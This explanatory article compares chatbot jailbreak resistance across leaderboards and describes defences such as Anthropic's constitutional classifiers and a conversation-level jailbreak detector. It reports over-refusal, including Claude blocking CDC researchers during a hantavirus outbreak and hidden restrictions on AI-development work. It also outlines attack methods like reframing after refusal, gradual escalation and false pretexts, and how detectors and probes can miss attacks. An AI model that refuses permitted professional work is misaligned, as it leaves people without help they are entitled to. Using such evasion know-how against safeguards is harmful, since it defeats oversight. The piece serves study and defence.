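Three of the four successful attacks came in the first round, before any escalation. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 firmly refused the first request but complied after the attacker reframed it. A single-turn test would have missed this failure, but one conversation is not enough to rank the models.

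### Tests of newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models above. FAR.AI, a non-profit in Berkeley that studies AI safety, tested four newer models in the week of July 13, 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from known techniques and another 500 with expert guidance. The requests concerned cyberattacks and mass-casualty weapons. The team called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas.

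| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 guided by experts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The $14,000 figure is a statistical estimate from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Finding no successes in 1,000 random jailbreaks suggests that fewer than about three in 1,000 would work, though some may still exist. A higher share would probably have produced at least one success (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

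This test has large enough samples to separate the two strong models from the two weak ones, but it provides little evidence about escalation. Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adapts to the model's replies and set any follow-up messages in advance. Some of their attacks also altered the system prompt, which a person using an app normally can't do.

Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which came before the two strong models. Grok 4.5 improved on Grok 4.3 in biology, where the number of universal jailbreaks found with expert guidance fell from ten to zero, but it had as many or more in the other four areas. They point out that someone refused by one model can try another, so the weakest widely available model matters a great deal.

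F5, another company that sells security products, keeps a monthly leaderboard based on common jailbreaks and related attacks. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 entered at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, according to F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026). This agrees with FAR.AI's result from a month earlier.

F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* gives a more recent top ten that includes some later models. Claude Sonnet 5 leads with 98.00 out of 100, and five other Claude models are on the list, including Claude Fable 5.1 with 92.30. Grok 4.7, at a high reasoning setting, is third with 93.31, so a developer can go from the bottom of a leaderboard to near the top within a few months. GPT-6 Luna is tenth with 89.15, and no Gemini model appears. Only 1.5 points separate third place from ninth, so the order in the middle of the list probably means little.

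Independent multi-turn results for the newest models are harder to find. Cisco's leaderboard lists more than 100 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.5, but no GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model. OpenAI and Anthropic have run multi-turn tests on their own recent models, but each company used its own requests and graders, so their scores can't show which model is more resistant.

### Where the rankings agree

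Success rates from different tests are not comparable, for the reasons Ulurmak and Kurban list. Model rankings are safer to compare, because each test applies the same rules to every model.

| Test | Order, most resistant first |
|---|---|
| Conley and Chang, single prompts | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast |
| Conley and Chang, multi-turn | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning |
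| *aiXamine*, PAIR | Claude-4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 |
| Timm and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (tied), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 |
| *ADVERSA* | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (tied), Claude Opus 4.6 |

In every test except the one with five conversations per model, Claude ranks first or ties for first, and a GPT model comes next or ties with it. Claude also did best in the CCDH test of consumer apps. Gemini and Grok rank lowest, but their order varies between tests, and Grok's rank in Cisco's data depends on whether it reasons before replying.

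The agreement among these tests is slightly weaker evidence than their number suggests, because testers use many of the same published jailbreaks. A model trained to resist those jailbreaks will do well in all of these tests but may do worse against new ones.

A model that ranks high overall can still do poorly on a particular subject. Through the API, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered Cantor and colleagues' narrow questions about suicide methods more often than any of the other four models.

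## Whether guardrails can be made to hold, and at what cost

A highly ranked model's guardrails can still be bypassed. In June 2026, Amazon's chief executive told White House officials that researchers had found a way to bypass the guardrails of Claude Fable 5. The administration imposed export restrictions, PBS reported, and Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off access for all the model's users. By mid-July the model was available again, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it.

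Guardrails can improve even if none of them stops every persistent user, though people often conflate the two issues when they discuss such cases. Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the rest. A user then needs 1/*p* attempts on average. If the provider cuts *p* from 1% to 0.01%, the average rises from 100 attempts to 10,000. A user who keeps trying will still get through eventually, but few people would try that many times.

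### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests leading models, often together with the companies that make them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, it reported finding a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, concludes more generally that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user, according to The Next Web. Nobody has proved this, but no leading chatbot is known to be an exception.

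The Institute also compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system. Experts had to invent a new attack for the later one, which took them over seven hours, or roughly 40 times as long. The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

The comparison is encouraging, but it covers only one pair of systems and one subject, biological misuse. The UK government described the change as happening "between model generations", but the Institute didn't name the systems, so part of the difference could be due to their coming from different companies rather than to progress over time. The 10-minute figure also depended on someone having already published a working attack. The figure of 40 therefore shouldn't be used to project progress into 2026, although FAR.AI's results from July also suggest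 that some companies have made attacks much harder.

Progress outside biology has been slower. The Institute often found the same model much easier to jailbreak on other subjects, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak at all. Basic, widely available attacks worked on some recent systems. Open-weight models are even harder to protect, because anyone who downloads one can cheaply remove its trained refusals, and the developer can't repair a copy on someone else's computer.

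More capable models do not automatically have stronger guardrails. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, models' scores on a standard test of ability accounted for under 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. The Institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work each company put into its defences.

### Defences that take in the whole conversation

Much of the work on guardrails has gone into adding layers to the basic defences. The defences best suited to escalation use more of the conversation, as with a classifier that checks the whole exchange, or more of the user's history.

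The provider can also train the chatbot itself on multi-turn examples. If nearly all the refusals in its training data are replies to an opening message, the model has had little training in refusing at the fifth turn. The new examples would include conversations that build towards a spoiler and end with a good refusal. They would also need to include equally long conversations that end innocently, or the model might learn to treat long chats as suspicious.

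Some models reason about the user's intent before they reply. The Institute credits part of the progress in biology to safety training such as OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about the company's safety rules before answering. In a long conversation, this gives the model a chance to infer the purpose of the questions taken together. Turning on reasoning halved the success rate of Cisco's multi-turn attacks on Grok, but the models that In and colleagues tested often recognised a harmful request and complied anyway.

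*D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead tries rewording the chatbot's replies so that the software steering an automated attack misjudges its progress.

Finally, the provider can ban the account, which is the only one of these measures that makes persistence itself costly.

### One detector, step by step

Hu and colleagues, who work for the security company Zscaler, published their conversation-level detector in June 2026. Given the conversation about the housekeeper, it would work like this:

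1. It labels each message as the user's or the chatbot's, and shortens long ones to 256 tokens.
2. A small language model reads each message separately and turns it into a list of 768 numbers that serves as a summary. It also keeps a list for every token.
3. A second network compares the summaries, taking into account their order and who wrote each one. At this stage it could register that the questions have narrowed from the plot to one character's afternoon.
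4. The same network can look back at particular words in any message, such as "her" in the final question.
5. It then calculates a probability that the conversation is a jailbreak, and flags it if the probability reaches 50%. It does so before seeing the reply to the latest message, so an app could use it to stop that reply.

The detector uses two stages to reduce computation. A model that reads a conversation as one text compares every token with every other. For 24 messages of 256 tokens each, that is about 38 million comparisons (6,144²) in each layer of the network. Reading the messages separately takes about 1.6 million (24 × 256²), and the second stage adds little. The saving matters because a provider would have to run the detector on every conversation, and nearly all of them are harmless.

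Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks. Roughly a tenth of the jailbreaks started on a harmless topic and moved gradually towards a forbidden one, and half relied on a false pretext, such as posing as a journalist. The harmless conversations included some that resembled attacks but had no bad intent, such as a book-club discussion that gets steadily more detailed. Without such examples, a detector might flag people for asking good follow-up questions.

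They then tested it on 14,038 other conversations:

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Same first stage, then a plain average of the summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reading only the latest few messages | 36.2% | 3.4% |

In the second row, the summaries are averaged, which discards the order of the messages and how one leads to another. The detector then missed about three times as many jailbreaks, so escalation apparently leaves evidence in how the messages relate to each other.

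The scores may still overstate how well the detector would work in real use. Most of the harmless conversations came from collections of ordinary chats, while the jailbreaks came from attack datasets or from software written to produce them, so a detector can score well partly by learning what each collection looks like. Nobody in the test was trying to beat this particular detector, and Hu and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work. The detector also reads only the latest 24 messages, about a dozen turns, so it isn't designed to catch drift over several weeks or a task that a user splits between chats.

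### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has paid people to attack its constitutional classifiers. The name comes from the "constitution", a written set of rules about which content is allowed, which Anthropic uses to produce the classifiers' training examples. To cover a new threat, the company can rewrite the rules and retrain the classifier without changing the chatbot.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the second. The table combines the papers' results with figures from Anthropic that NeuronFeed and Blockchain News' *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate from 86% to 4.4%* also repeat.

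| | 2025 version | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacks | Success fell from 86% to 4.4% | – |
| Attacks by people | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours (prototype) | No universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours |
| Refusals in ordinary use | Up 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% of traffic |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

Two of the 2025 results come from different systems. The 183 people who spent 3,000 hours on attacks were attacking a prototype, while the small rise in refusals was measured on a later version that Anthropic had made more practical to use. Anthropic reports that the later version was about as robust, but the attacks on the prototype are not direct evidence of that.

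The 2026 test's finding of "no universal jailbreak" is also narrower than it sounds, because an attack counted only if it got answers to all eight target questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would give. An attack that got seven answers would not have counted, so the result is weak evidence about whether the guardrails would stop a user who needs only one. Blockchain News reports that two types of attack still worked on the earlier version.

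The newer system is cheaper because it doesn't examine everything equally closely. While Claude writes, it computes activations anyway, and a linear probe takes a weighted sum of them:

score = *w* · *x* + *b*

Here *x* is the list of activations, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The calculation takes almost no computation, so the probe can screen all traffic. If the score is high, the system passes the exchange to a stronger classifier, which Anthropic designed to read both sides of the conversation, since a question that looks harmless alone may look harmful alongside the reply.

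Any classifier can catch more attacks by flagging more conversations. To compare designs fairly, the researchers first adjusted each one until it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and only then measured how many attacks got through. At that setting, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. (Anthropic ran all these tests on its own product, but FAR.AI's independent result for Claude points the same way.)

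### One malicious conversation in 10,000

In Anthropic's sample of 5,000 conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals, too few to distinguish from chance. If the true increase is that size, there would be 38,000 extra refusals in every 10 million conversations, and perhaps very few of them would involve malicious users.

If 1 conversation in 10,000 were malicious, a detector that caught 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would mostly flag harmless conversations. In ten million conversations, it would catch 950 of the 1,000 malicious ones and flag 99,990 harmless ones, or about 105 false alarms for each correct one.

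If *b* is the share of conversations that are malicious, *t* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags, then

false alarms per true alarm = *f* × (1 − *b*) / (*t* × *b*)

When misuse is rare, most of the improvement in the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones has to come from reducing wrong flags. Catching every malicious conversation instead of 95% would only lower the ratio from 105 to 100, while cutting the rate of wrong flags from 1% to 0.05% would lower it to about 5.

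A detector's flags can look far more reliable in a test where jailbreaks are common than they would where jailbreaks are rare. About 96% of the flags from Hu and colleagues' detector were correct, but 42% of the test conversations were jailbreaks. If only 1 in 10,000 conversations were a jailbreak, the same detector would raise about 304 false alarms for each jailbreak it caught.

Checking flagged conversations with a second detector helps. If it had the same error rates as the first and made errors independently, about 900 malicious and 1,000 harmless conversations would remain flagged. It therefore makes sense to screen conversations with a classifier that uses little compute, then run a more thorough one on those it flags. In practice, though, detectors tend to make the same mistakes. If one classifier wrongly flags a virologist's question, the next probably will too.

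### Bans and repeated flags

The arithmetic is different for accounts because evidence can build up over many conversations. If 1 *user* in 10,000 is malicious and the other numbers stay the same, the odds that a user means harm are about 1 to 105 after one flag. A second, unrelated flag multiplies those odds by 95 (the ratio of 95% to 1%), bringing them close to even, and a third raises the probability that the user means harm to about 99%.

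Counting flags works only if the flags are unrelated, and a virologist's work can raise them repeatedly, just as a malicious user's plan can. Banning users by the count alone would therefore eventually ban many virologists. Someone has to read the conversations, and even then the user's intent may be unclear. In September 2026, Anthropic described about 35 research efforts with worrying activity that it had found in 30 days of use, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. Some of the users had evaded regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the company blocked them, but Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't be sure whether they intended harm or were doing legitimate science.

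A ban limits how often a person can try. Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak has a 1% chance of working and a 5% chance of getting the account banned, and otherwise the user tries again. Without bans, the user succeeds eventually. With them, the chance of succeeding first is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) ≈ 17%

Someone who can open five accounts gets that back up to about 60%, so a ban's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to sign up again. A ban also can't undo the harm from answers the user has already received. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a user who received detailed instructions for a poison and only afterwards wrote of wanting to kill their parents.

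A banned user can move to another chatbot. OpenAI suspended the accounts of people who had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, but The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that the company did not tell the authorities. No US law directly required it to, according to Digi.no, though a bill introduced in May 2026 would require companies to report evidence of dangerous threats.

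The share of bans that are mistaken is unknown. Anthropic overturned about 3% of the bans that users appealed in the second half of 2025, but some wrongly banned users may not appeal. OpenAI publishes reports on what it describes as a selection of the misuse it has stopped, so an error rate can't be calculated from them either.

### The outbreak on the cruise ship

Over-refusal interfered with public health work in 2026, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was tracing a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship. Digi.no reports that Claude refused to answer questions containing the word "pathogen", and The Next Web reports that it blocked CDC researchers. Both outlets rely on the Journal's investigation, so their reports are not independent evidence. Neither mentions which version of Claude the agency used or how long the problem lasted.

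A classifier that treats words about pathogens as a warning is likely to flag epidemiologists by mistake, because they use those words all day, almost always for good reasons. It will rarely affect ordinary users, few of whom write about pathogens.

A low average refusal rate can hide a high rate on one topic. Suppose a classifier refuses 0.05% of all conversations, as Anthropic's newer one does, and 1 conversation in 200 is about biology. If all the refusals fall on those, the classifier refuses 10% of conversations about biology, which makes the chatbot unreliable for people who work in the field. The low over-refusal rates in Anthropic's own tests could hide similar differences, because they are averages over 16 policy areas.

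Anthropic has been unusually open about choosing to over-refuse. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a classifier sent almost all biology queries to a weaker model when Fable 5 launched. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months. Over the summer, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe exempt harmless uses in more detail, and an update on August 7 cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. People with questions about symptoms or lab results benefited most. The update still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

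### Who should bear the cost

Those who want stricter refusals argue that answering a harmful request is worse than refusing a harmless one. Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* describes Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who wants companies to restrict more biology to approved users. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, told the Times that the company accepts "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution". At 105 false alarms per true one, refusals do more good than harm only if a correct refusal prevents more than 105 times the harm that a mistaken one causes. Refusing to help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people easily meets that condition if a mistaken refusal only annoys a student.

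The cruise ship is a problem for this argument because a mistaken refusal there could have done more than annoy the user. If it had delayed tracing an infection, people might have fallen ill. Knowledge that can be used for harm also has beneficial uses more often than an outsider might expect. Anthropic points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they are trying to protect people from, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

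The estimated benefit of refusals should also include only the harm they prevent. The UK AI Security Institute expects strong safeguards to delay misuse rather than end it, because the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling. In 2025 it estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. It still considers the delay valuable because it gives governments and other defenders time to prepare. Researchers who can't use the best model in the meantime might consider the delay less worthwhile.

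OpenAI's executives reportedly gave more weight to that researcher. According to The Decoder, they told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers, while employees kept finding problematic answers about biology. Both companies face this trade-off, and each has had complaints about the mistakes that its choice makes more likely.

Over-refusal is worse when users can't see it, because they don't know to report it or go elsewhere. Fable 5 originally had hidden restrictions on work to develop advanced AI models. After criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the restrictions visible, though it warned that false positives might increase while it refined the classifiers.

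Anthropic's help page for the filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that blocked users rephrase the question or explain its legitimate purpose. Those are reasonable steps for a biology teacher, but people who want to get past the guardrails take them too, and an explanation is weak evidence of intent because anyone can type one.

Checking who the user is provides stronger evidence. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to some Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. If only 1 in a million verified users were malicious, the detector in the example would raise over 10,000 false alarms among them for each true one, so it would make sense to relax it for them and keep it strict for everyone else. Verification can fail, since a malicious person may have a real job at a laboratory. It also favours people with a recognised employer. An epidemiologist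 at the CDC should have little trouble proving who she is, but a student or a scientist at a small, remote clinic may have to use the weaker model.
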